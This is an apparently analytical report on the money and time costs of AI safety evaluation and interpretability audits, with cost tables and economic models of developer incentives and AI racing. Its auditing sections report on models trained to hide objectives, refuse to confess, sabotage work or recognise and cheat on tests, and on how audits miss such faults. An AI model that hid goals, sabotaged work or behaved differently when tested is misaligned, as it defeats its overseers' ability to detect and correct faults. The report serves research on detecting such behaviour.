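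Across all the models in the data, the cost of a benchmark run stayed level or rose. The average was roughly constant for the software benchmark, but the evidence there is thinnest, with only 21 prices. Gundlach and colleagues also left out newer agent benchmarks, which tend to cost more, so their data probably understate the rise in what testers spend.

Releases in 2026 mostly fit the pattern. Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored input by 75% for Fable 5.1, which saved about $1.40 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, but the cost per task still rose from $3.14 to $3.76 because the model generated about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5. Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, used about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026).

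The total cost of running the whole index also rose. The Decoder reported a cost of $1,510 for Claude Opus 4.5 around the start of 2026 and $4,970 for Opus 4.8 in June, though changes to the index may explain some of the difference.

Harder tests cost more to run, even on the same model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at $10.85 per task on a newer version of the index, about three times the September figure. The company may also have changed how it averages costs, so the harder tasks may not account for the whole increase.

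Higher token prices do not always make a model more expensive to test. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task, even though its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has since put the new model's price at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a cut of 20%. Testing the new model is cheaper only if it uses less than 1.25 times as many tokens as the old one.

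### What safety evaluations add

Most of these benchmarks measure how capable a model is. A safety evaluation asks whether a model could help someone do harm, or would do harm itself. Rare behaviour needs many attempts. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each attempt, the number of attempts that gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

*n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p*

Testing for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts, or about $5,500 at Kapoor and colleagues' average price. If the behaviour occurs once in 100,000 attempts, testing for it takes 300,000 attempts, or about $550,000. The tester has to repeat these attempts for each new version of the model.

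Testing a model more times does not help if it behaves well because it recognises the test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and work out when someone is evaluating them. This is one reason to supplement behavioural tests with interpretability.

Other safety evaluations need people. In red-teaming, experts try to make a model produce harmful output. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help and a control group does so without it. The prices above cover computing and automatic grading, but not these experts or the staff of evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

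The size of an uplift study follows from the effect it has to detect. If *p₀* is the success rate of the control group and *p₁* the rate with the model, each group needs about

*n = 7.84 · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²*

people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 20% to 40%, this gives 79 people per group. If each works for 16 hours at $50 an hour, a group costs $63,200 and the study $126,400. For a rise from 20% to 30%, each group needs 291 people and costs $232,800.

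The same control group may serve for several models, as long as the other tools available to it stay the same. The group that gets the model's help is a per-model cost, because each model needs a new one.

Testers can also run short of time and access. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and reach its usage limit before finishing a large evaluation. A larger computing budget would not remove that limit.

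### Ways to spend less

Benchmarks made of single questions can be shortened substantially with little effect on the results. Hugging Face describes research on HELM, a large set of such tests, in which 100 to 200 times less computing gave nearly the same ranking of models. The comparable saving for agent benchmarks is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, because they have fewer tasks to begin with and each remaining task still takes many steps.

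Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that every agent solves or every agent fails doesn't help rank them. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. The method first needs the full results of at least five to ten agents, and it failed on SciCode, a science programming benchmark with only four tasks in the 30% to 70% range.

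Testing agents on fewer tasks preserved their rankings much better than their scores. Ndzomga tested several methods of choosing tasks on agents whose results had not been used to make the choice. In the hardest conditions, the best methods still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but the predicted scores accounted for as little as 54% of the variation in the true scores.

That is a serious limitation for safety tests, which are usually meant to determine whether a model can do something dangerous, not whether it ranks above another model. The filter also discards tasks that nearly all earlier agents failed, even though the first model to succeed at one of them may be what a safety tester is looking for.

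Shi and colleagues shorten the tasks instead of dropping them. They train two small classifiers on transcripts of earlier agents, one to predict success and one to predict failure. The software checks both after every step and stops the run once either classifier's confidence is high enough. The results below are for SWE-bench Verified, with each agent's own runs left out of the training data.

| Confidence required | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
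|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 63% | 82% | 4.1 points |
| 0.90 | 43% | 55% | 2.3 points |
| 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| 0.97 | 17% | 22% | 0.6 points |

On Terminal-Bench, the savings fell to 18% of steps, with an error of 2 points, when the classifiers had not been trained on the agent's scaffold. Early stopping also makes a safety test less informative, since nobody sees what the agent would have done in the rest of the run.

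Testers could save more by sharing results. Hugging Face says that developers, academics and auditors often pay to run the same models on the same benchmarks, then publish only a final score. If they published full transcripts in a common format, the next team could spend its budget on new tests. The field would then pay part of the per-model cost only once, but sharing would not reduce the cost of testing a model that nobody has tested yet.

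### Ten versions in a year

Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a model in a year and tests each one. The estimate below assumes:

- Each version takes the five benchmarks in the June 2026 table eight times, at the Claude 5 price of $5,699 per pass.
- Experts spend 100 hours per version on red-teaming and reading transcripts, at $100 an hour.
- The developer pays once for 200 hours of software work at the same rate, and for a human baseline as large as RE-Bench's.

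| | Paid once | Per version | Ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and human baseline | $76,800 | – | $76,800 |
| Eight passes | – | $45,592 | $455,920 |
| Expert work | – | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $76,800 | $55,592 | $632,720 |

About 88% of the cost recurs with each version. At the Gemini 3.1 Pro prices, the total would be about $397,000. A single pass per version at the Claude price would reduce the total to $234,000, but the results would be much noisier. An outside tester would have to pay these list prices, while a developer running its own model pays only for the computing.

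The developer could run every task on two major versions and a reduced set on the eight smaller updates. If Ndzomga's overall reduction of 63% also held for these benchmarks, the total would fall from $633,000 to about $403,000. Early stopping would probably save less on the reduced set than on the full one, because the remaining tasks are the ones whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

An uplift study would cost more than all of this. With one control group for the year and a new group of 79 people for each version, it would add $695,000, more than doubling the original bill. A developer might therefore reserve such studies for major versions and use cheaper tests to check whether an update has changed the model enough to need one.

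The estimate also leaves out tests during development, when a team may run a benchmark dozens of times. Two dozen passes through SWE-bench Verified would add about $17,000 per version. If the cost of running the developer's models tripled the following year, the same eighty passes would cost about $1.37 million. A tripling is the slowest rise that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the best models.

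## What interpretability finds for the money

A tool that costs a dollar per model is still poor value if it finds only problems the auditor already knew about. To compare tools, an auditor needs to divide the added spending on each tool by the number of additional problems it finds.

### Cost per additional problem found

Suppose an auditor has 100 models, 5 of them faulty, and behavioural tests catch 3. The auditor then takes internal readings of all 100 models at $500 each and catches 1 more. The readings may also flag the 3 that the tests caught, but the auditor already knew about those, and so has spent $50,000 to find one additional faulty model.

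False alarms add to this. If the readings also flag 20% of the 95 healthy models, the auditor has 20 new alarms, of which 19 are false. An expert has to investigate all 20 to find the real one. The full cost is

*cost per additional problem = (N·c + A·h·w) / D*

where *N* is the number of models, *c* the cost of reading each one, *A* the number of alarms, *h* the expert hours per alarm, *w* the hourly wage and *D* the number of extra problems. The table assumes 20 hours per alarm at $100 an hour.

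| Healthy models flagged | New alarms | Expert hours | Expert cost | Cost per additional problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 | $2,000 | $52,000 |
| 20% | 20 | 400 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| 60% | 58 | 1,160 | $116,000 | $166,000 |

Sharing a tool lowers only *c*. If sharing cut the cost of a reading from $500 to $50, the middle row would fall from $90,000 to $45,000. Even with a free tool, the expert work would still cost $40,000.

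The auditor could also spend the money on more behavioural tests. At Kapoor and colleagues' average price, $500 buys about 270 more attempts per model, which gives a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 90 attempts. The readings are a better use of the money only if they reveal more than those attempts would.

In a real audit, nobody knows how many faults there are, so nobody can calculate *D*. Researchers therefore plant faults, as Wu and Che did with their invented dessert brand. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is.

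### The auditing game

Anthropic ran a well-known test of this kind in 2025. Researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and hide this objective, and four teams tried to discover it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams' tools included SAEs, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting active features helped reveal the objective.

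People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that can repeat it many times. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%.

Interpretability tools and semantic search, which searches the training data by meaning, were key to winning the game. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the game, later took the success of semantic search mainly as a sign that interpretability beats other methods on fewer tasks than expected. But semantic search requires the training data, which outside auditors rarely have. The agents' results also come from a single model, and Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the agents.

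### Benchmarks with and without internal tools

AuditBench covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total, using either documents describing the behaviour or conversations demonstrating it, and then either a weaker or a stronger method to teach the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

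| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and bulk prompts that start the model's reply for it | 51.6% |
| Chat and bulk prompts that make the model write as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and bulk prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |

In each of the three best tools, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the agent reads the results. None of these tools uses activations, whereas steering adds a pattern to them that is meant to make the model more honest.

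Internal tools helped most on the easiest models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone and 86.6% for bulk plain-text prompts. On models given the stronger training, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

How valuable an SAE looks depends on whether it is compared with chat or with bulk plain-text prompts. When an easy model was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat, 8 with an SAE, 14 with an Activation Oracle and 15 with the bulk prompts.

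Internal tools can also waste an investigator's time. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and that agents then pursued these false leads. In other cases the agent did not use good evidence it had. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

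In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much tools that examine a model's internals improve predictions of its decisions when a few decisions have already been observed. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car described by ten properties. An agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with a tool's output for each, and had to predict the model's other decisions. The results below are for models that had not learned to explain themselves.

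| Information in addition to the ten decisions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| SAE features | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing, which maps the steps of a computation | 73.3% |
| Gradients | 77.9% |
| Relevance patching, a refinement of gradients | 79.7% |

Gradients measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer. They need no dictionary or labels, so the gradient-based tools, which were the most useful in this test, were also among the cheapest to set up. Relevance patching added about 10 points when the agent saw only three decisions, and less as the number of decisions grew. Internal readings are therefore worth more when each behavioural test is expensive. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours and $600 trying 78 variations, but improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

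When the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, asking them about it gave 81.8%, more than any internal tool. Zhong and colleagues warn that studies without such a baseline may credit interpretability with findings that researchers would also have obtained by asking the model a good question.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may make tools that read a model's activations look better than they are. A model that hides a secret word often has that word in its activations even when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an investigator can look for words that seem out of place. Natural behaviours usually depend on something in the prompt, so they may be harder to spot this way.

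In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent search ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and edit the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether an edit would change a behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with access to an Activation Oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE as well. None of the tools helped across 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. In tests with various settings, they changed AUROC, the probability that a true claim gets a higher score than a false one, by between −0.012 and +0.004. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and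 the behaviour, but they stated the connection between them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The readings cost at most 48 cents per claim. Opus could request up to 160 descriptions from the autoencoder for each claim. At the earlier figures of 500 tokens per description and $1 per million tokens, generating all 160 cost 8 cents, and Opus reading them at $5 per million cost another 40 cents. A complete investigation by editing prompts cost about $1.90, not counting the cost of running Gemma. The readings were not better value despite their lower price, because they gave no overall improvement, while the investigation found causes.

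Editing the prompt may not reveal whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues consider internal tools most valuable in such cases. But the tools' answers are hard to check in these cases, so their failure on questions with known answers is a bad sign. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, calls it an open challenge to make such tools useful to AI investigators.

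### SAEs compared with probes

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting prompts with harmful intent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors for Gemma 2 9B on 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which included different jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful.

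An ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A detector based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them well but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

The team had expected the opposite, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. This happened partly because the SAE had lost information. When the researchers trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones.

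The price difference makes the result worse for SAEs. The earlier estimate for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on a model of similar size was $1,775. A probe needs only labelled prompts, which the SAE detector also needed.

The SAE did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of its best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the probe's success. Smith and colleagues point out that because the flaw was in the data, an SAE for a different model could also have found it. One SAE could therefore be used to check data for many models without any connector, which would make its cost fixed.

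### Poor value or the wrong test?

Smith and colleagues took their result as evidence that the field had invested too much in SAEs. They also cite disappointing results on removing knowledge from models and steering them, and they moved their own research towards other methods. But Google DeepMind continued to work on dictionaries and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

The opposing view is that probes and dictionaries serve different purposes. A dictionary can reveal a problem that nobody thought to probe for, such as the hidden objective in the auditing game or the question marks in DeepMind's data. Marks argued that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs because even a perfect dictionary might not produce better detectors than an ordinary probe. A commenter on *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* accepted that such results matter little to people who want SAEs only for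 discovery, but still counted them as a reason to expect SAEs to be less useful in practice.

A DeepMind researcher replied to Marks that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concept. There are also cheaper ways to discover problems. Other researchers have found accidental patterns by reading the texts that activate a probe most strongly. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In each case, the models named the cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

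That test starts after someone has noticed the behaviour and described it. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a different use, scanning many conversations for unusual readings. Marks sees most of the value in correcting a model's reasoning when nobody has the data to isolate the fault. In his example, researchers used SAE features to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

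Probes are clearly better value for a property that an auditor can name and collect examples of. To justify its cost for discovery, a dictionary has to find problems that varied prompting misses, and in AuditBench it rarely did. The best remaining case for dictionaries is a model whose fault doesn't show up under prompting and whose training data the auditor cannot search. AuditBench's hardest models come closest to this, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on them. However, the SAE in those tests was built for the original Llama model and may have lacked features for the planted behaviours. A dictionary trained on each model might do better, but its cost would no longer be shared across models.

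### Validation as a recurring cost

If a tool finds nothing, the model may be healthy or the tool may have missed the fault. Suppose a share *p* of models is faulty, and the tool flags a share *s* of faulty models and a share *f* of healthy ones. The probability that a model with a clean result is faulty is

*p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]*

If a model has a 5% chance of containing a fault (*p*) and a tool wrongly flags 20% of sound models (*f*), a clean result lowers that chance to 1.3% when the tool catches 80% of faults. When it catches only 20%, the chance stays at 5%. The auditor therefore has to know the share of faults the tool catches (*s*), and measuring it requires models with planted faults.

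A few successes provide little information about *s*. If a tool finds all *n* planted flaws, the lower limit of *s* at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 37% for 3 flaws, 81% for 14 and 95% for 59.

Anthropic has tested its own pre-release audit in this way, using behavioural methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and an expert with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. By the formula, catching all three saboteurs rules out only detection rates below 37%. None of the three had learned to hide.

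The test also shows why audits still need expert hours. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but it disappeared in the averages because all five models misbehaved in minor ways. The expert found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. The two benign models also showed warning signs, which Treutlein and colleagues say a real audit would have to follow up.

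Results from one set of planted flaws may not hold for another. Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train small OLMo and Gemma models to show the same behaviours, and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often. On these models, Activation Oracles led an investigator to the behaviour 41% of the time on average. The researchers then copied the behaviours into fresh models by training them on the first models' answers, and the rate fell to 16%. It was 11% for models that had learned the behaviour during a realistic version of their original training.

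An auditor who validates a tool only on easily detected flaws will put too much trust in results that show no flaws. The training methods that made behaviours easiest to find also differed between OLMo and Gemma. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that a tool validated on one base model needs further tests on others, which makes validation a per-model cost, or at best a per-family cost.

### How much of the validation can be shared

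The recipes for planting flaws are a fixed cost. Sheshadri and colleagues used the same training data to plant their 14 behaviours in a second model, Qwen 3 14B. They have published their models and software, as have Zhong and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues, so anyone can test a new tool on hundreds of existing models. For each new base model, someone still has to plant the flaws, run the tool again and check the results.

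Suppose this costs $10,000 each time. Adding that to the $90,000 from the earlier example gives the following totals for finding one additional problem among 100 models.

| What needs its own validation | Validation cost | Total per additional problem |
|---|---|---|
| One base model for all 100 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Five base models | $50,000 | $140,000 |
| Every model separately | $1,000,000 | $1,090,000 |

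The cost of validation depends mostly on whether a result for a base model also holds for its fine-tuned versions. In Szablewski and colleagues' tests, the way a model learned a behaviour changed how easily the tools found it, so results may not carry over. But some validation may not need repeating, since the results hardly changed when they retrained one family of models on the same data in a different order.

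Copying behaviours into fresh models is a relatively cheap way to make hard tests and does not require access to the original training process. But if everyone uses the same published test models, developers may tune their tools to the flaws in those models. Anthropic acknowledges this may have happened with its agents in the auditing game. Auditors could avoid this by sharing the recipes and planting different flaws, but each would then have to pay for the training.

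## How the cost structure changes a developer's incentives

Each developer decides for itself whether to pay for a check, so a check may not happen even when it would be worth its cost to the field as a whole. A developer first decides whether to build a tool, and the fixed cost matters only to this decision. Before each release, it then decides whether to use the tool.

### Building a tool and using it

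Suppose a tool has a chance *p* of revealing a fault that other tests missed. Releasing the faulty model would cost the developer *L*, and repairing it first costs *R*. Each check costs *a* and delays the release by *t* days, at a cost of *m* per day. The net value of a check is

*v = p(L − R) − a − t·m*

A developer that plans *N* releases gains from building the tool if *N·v* is greater than the fixed cost *F*. Once the tool is built, *F* is a sunk cost, so each check is worth running whenever *v* is positive.

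If repairing a fault would cost a developer more than releasing the model with it, the developer gains nothing from knowing about the fault, and loses if the finding obliges it to act. Repair is more likely to be the costlier option for the developer when other people bear most of the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing companies that share the risk of a catastrophe. Each company counts only the part of its added hazard that falls on itself, which is a third if there are three equal companies.

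### Slow and fast releases

Google has recently released models on both slow and fast schedules. Gemini 4 Argon, which reached selected users on 30 September 2026, was Google DeepMind's first proprietary model above the small, fast Flash class in over seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November and was the fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

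Argon opened to everyone on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Neon replaced it in the Gemini app about five weeks later, as Constantin reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026). An interpretability tool built specifically for Argon would have had about five weeks to recover its cost in the app.

Compare a developer that releases two models a year with one that releases 26, slightly below Google's autumn pace. The figures are invented:

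- The tool has a 5% chance of finding a fault in each release. An undetected fault costs the developer $1 million a week until the next release, and a repair costs $500,000.
- A separate tool costs $200,000 per model and delays the release by five days.
- A shared tool costs $600,000 to build, then $20,000 and one day's delay per model. It lasts a year.
- Each day's delay costs $20,000.

| | Two releases a year | 26 releases a year |
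|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from findings, per release | $1,275,000 | $75,000 |
| Separate tool, cost per release with delay | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Shared tool, cost per release with delay | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Net gain for the year, separate tools | $1,950,000 | −$5,850,000 |
| Net gain for the year, shared tool | $1,870,000 | $310,000 |

The slow developer does slightly better with separate tools, because its two releases are just below the break-even number of 2.3. The fast developer can afford only the shared tool. With separate tools, it would pay the per-model cost 26 times, but it would gain no more from finding faults than the slow developer does, because both have models in use for 52 weeks a year.

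The fast developer also has little room for costs to rise, since each check with the shared tool gains it only $35,000. If a repair cost $1 million instead of $500,000, its gain would fall to $10,000 per check, or $260,000 a year. The developer would then not build the tool, but it would use one it already had. If a repair cost more than $1.2 million, it would stop checking even after paying for the tool. The slow developer would stop only if a repair cost more than $25.2 million.

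False alarms reduce the margin further. If the tool flags 20% of sound models and an expert needs two and a half working days to clear each one, the extra delay costs an average of $9,500 per release. But catching a fault that would carry over into later models is worth more, and the developer may not need to check every release to do so.

The example assumes that attaching the shared tool stays cheap, but it may not if releases are frequent. Artificial Analysis scored Neon only one point above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, but Neon generated text almost twice as fast. Models with nearly the same score can differ internally, so each release may add to the cost of testing the tool.

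Delay can also damage a developer's reputation. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google's chief executive had promised for June, had still not appeared. Google's best model ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index, and Meta's chief AI officer publicly mocked the company. Google's ranking recovered at the end of that month, when Google's Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index.

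Pressure of this kind can affect safety decisions. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Those who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A game is weak evidence about how companies behave, but this one suggests that a developer is most likely to skip a check when a rival is ahead.

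### Who pays for a shared tool

A fixed cost favours developers with many releases. In the example, the $600,000 comes to about $23,000 per release for the fast developer and $300,000 for the slow one. Smaller developers could spread the cost over their combined releases, but a tool that anyone can use is a public good, so each would rather the others paid for it.

The strength of this temptation depends on the size of the group. In the earlier example, three developers with four models each would pay 353 instead of 400 if they split the fixed cost of 1,000. If one dropped out, the other two would have to pay 520 each and would give up the project, so all three have a reason to stay.

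With four developers, each would pay only 270. But if one dropped out, the remaining three would still build the tool at 353 each, and the fourth could attach its models for 20. So every developer would like to be the one that drops out, but if two do, nobody builds the tool.

Free tools from outside can also lead a developer to do less safety work of its own. *Notes on risk compensation*, an economic analysis that uses AI as its main example, calls this crowding out. If a university publishes a tool and a developer then closes its own project, the field gains only the difference between what the tool adds and what the project would have added.

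### Tools that also improve the product

Some findings help a developer sell its models. For example, Anthropic's explainer helped researchers find the faulty training data that made Claude answer English questions in Russian. If each check also saved $30,000 in ordinary debugging, the fast developer's yearly gain from the shared tool would rise from $310,000 to $1.09 million.

Amodei argues that interpretability has commercial value because some customers cannot use a model whose decisions they cannot explain. In mortgage lending, for example, the law can require an explanation. Anthropic therefore plans to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" in such industries, and Amodei tells competitors who dislike the idea to invest more in interpretability themselves.

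The same benefit discourages sharing, because the advantage lasts only while rivals lack the tool. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that advances spread between AI companies through products, new hires and conversations, so secrecy may not preserve the advantage for long. Developers still publish some tools, such as Google DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma. But a company can publish a method and a tool for an open-weight model while keeping the version for its best model private.

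### The safety tax

The safety tax is the extra cost of deploying a safe AI system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, build it into a model in which developers divide their computing power between safety and performance. In slightly changed notation, a developer's safety is

*s = A · X^α · y^(−θ)*

Here *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, *X* is the compute it uses for safety, and *y* is the performance of its AI. *A* measures how much safety each unit of compute produces. *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high *θ* means a high safety tax.

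A cheaper interpretability tool raises *A*, while one that keeps working as models become more capable lowers *θ*. A shared dictionary might do only the first, if it is cheap for today's models but leaves a growing remainder in larger ones. *A* and *θ* would then both be high.

When a tool reduces the compute needed for safety, developers in this model cut their safety compute, which offsets part of the gain in safety. When disasters are already unlikely, the equations imply that safety grows in proportion to *A^(1/(1+α))*. With *α* = 0.5, doubling *A* raises the odds of safety by 59% instead of 100%, because each developer cuts its safety compute by 37%. Odds of 100 to 1 become 159 to 1, so the chance that a developer causes a disaster falls from 1% to 0.6%. It would have fallen to 0.5% if the developer had kept its safety compute the same.

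Cheaper compute has a less certain effect, because it also makes better performance cheaper. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper compute reduces safety if *θ > α/β*, where *β* measures how fast performance grows with compute. If *α* and *β* are equal, this holds for any *θ* above 1. Falling hardware prices could therefore make AI development more dangerous even while making interpretability cheaper.

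Helping a single developer also has mixed effects. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger by intensifying the race. Jensen and colleagues studied compute prices, not tools, but a private tool that improves its owner's products could have similar effects.

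### Cheaper safety in a race

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), covers the case where safety reduces a team's lead. In it, *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c − s*, wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, when teams don't mind who succeeds, to 1, when they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

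If nobody knows any team's capability, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*. Winning is worth *s·e* more than losing, so the gain is *ε·s·e/μ*. The price is an extra chance *ε* of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the price:

*s = μ/(e·n)*

If this is more than 1, teams choose full safety. With three teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1.5, safety is 0.5, so the winner's AI causes a disaster half the time.

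To add a cheaper tool, let a safety level of *s* cost *k·s* points instead of *s*. The score becomes *c − k·s*. Dividing it by *k* gives *c/k − s*, which is the original race with *μ/k* in place of *μ*. Safety is now

*s = μ/(k·e·n)*

If *k* falls from 1 to 0.75, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and at *k* = 0.5 it reaches 1. Each team gives up as many points for safety as before but gets more safety in return.

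When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead *Δ* over the second team. This level is *Δ/e* in the original model and *Δ/(k·e)* with the cheaper tool, again up to a limit of 1. Amodei makes a similar argument for restricting chip exports to China. He says that democracies with a lead of a year or two could use part of it to make interpretability work before they build much more powerful AI.

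### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability is a matter of luck, so a team cannot respond to better safety tools by building something more dangerous. *Notes on risk compensation* allows that response. People outside a company do an amount *S* of safety work, and the company then chooses a capability level *C*. It avoids catastrophe with probability *e^(−C/S)*, where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Its expected benefit is

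*e^(−C/S) · (C + k)*

where *k* is how much better the company considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The best choice is *C = S − k*, or zero if that is negative. If *k* = 0, doubling the safety work doubles the capability, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does.

If *k* is positive, safety work can increase the danger. The table uses *k* = 1 and assumes that capability above 3 brings no further benefit.

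| Safety work *S* | Capability chosen | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

At first the technology is too dangerous to use. Some safety work makes it worth using, and using it creates a risk that did not exist before. Once extra capability adds no value, more safety work only reduces the risk. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) discusses the first part of this pattern as the "dangerous valley problem".

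Early improvements in aircraft safety led to more crashes in total because more people became willing to fly. Later improvements made flying much safer, because airlines gain little from flying recklessly. Drivers in NASCAR, an American motor racing series, gain a lot from going slightly faster, and the evidence that they take more risks in safer cars is especially strong. AI development is closer to motor racing if a small lead in capability brings large rewards.

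Competition between companies can produce the same result. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model in which companies use a safety breakthrough to build riskier systems until the benefit is gone. Total safety rises only when safety becomes so cheap that companies increase performance until further gains are too expensive. The model can also produce a net increase in risk, but only under assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely.

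The danger is greater if a developer trusts its tools too much. Suppose the developer believes twice as much safety work has been done as really has. With *k* = 0, it chooses *C = 2S*, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 37% to 14%. A tool that often misses faults could therefore be worse than no tool if the developer takes its clean results at face value.

*AI Safety* (2024) describes how harm can increase even if the developer doesn't choose more risk. Chalk improves a climber's grip, so a climber who is bound to fall eventually will fall from higher up. Similarly, a tool that prevents small failures might postpone the first failure until AI systems are more powerful. The argument assumes that the failure will come anyway, so it doesn't apply to a tool that gives developers time to remove the cause.

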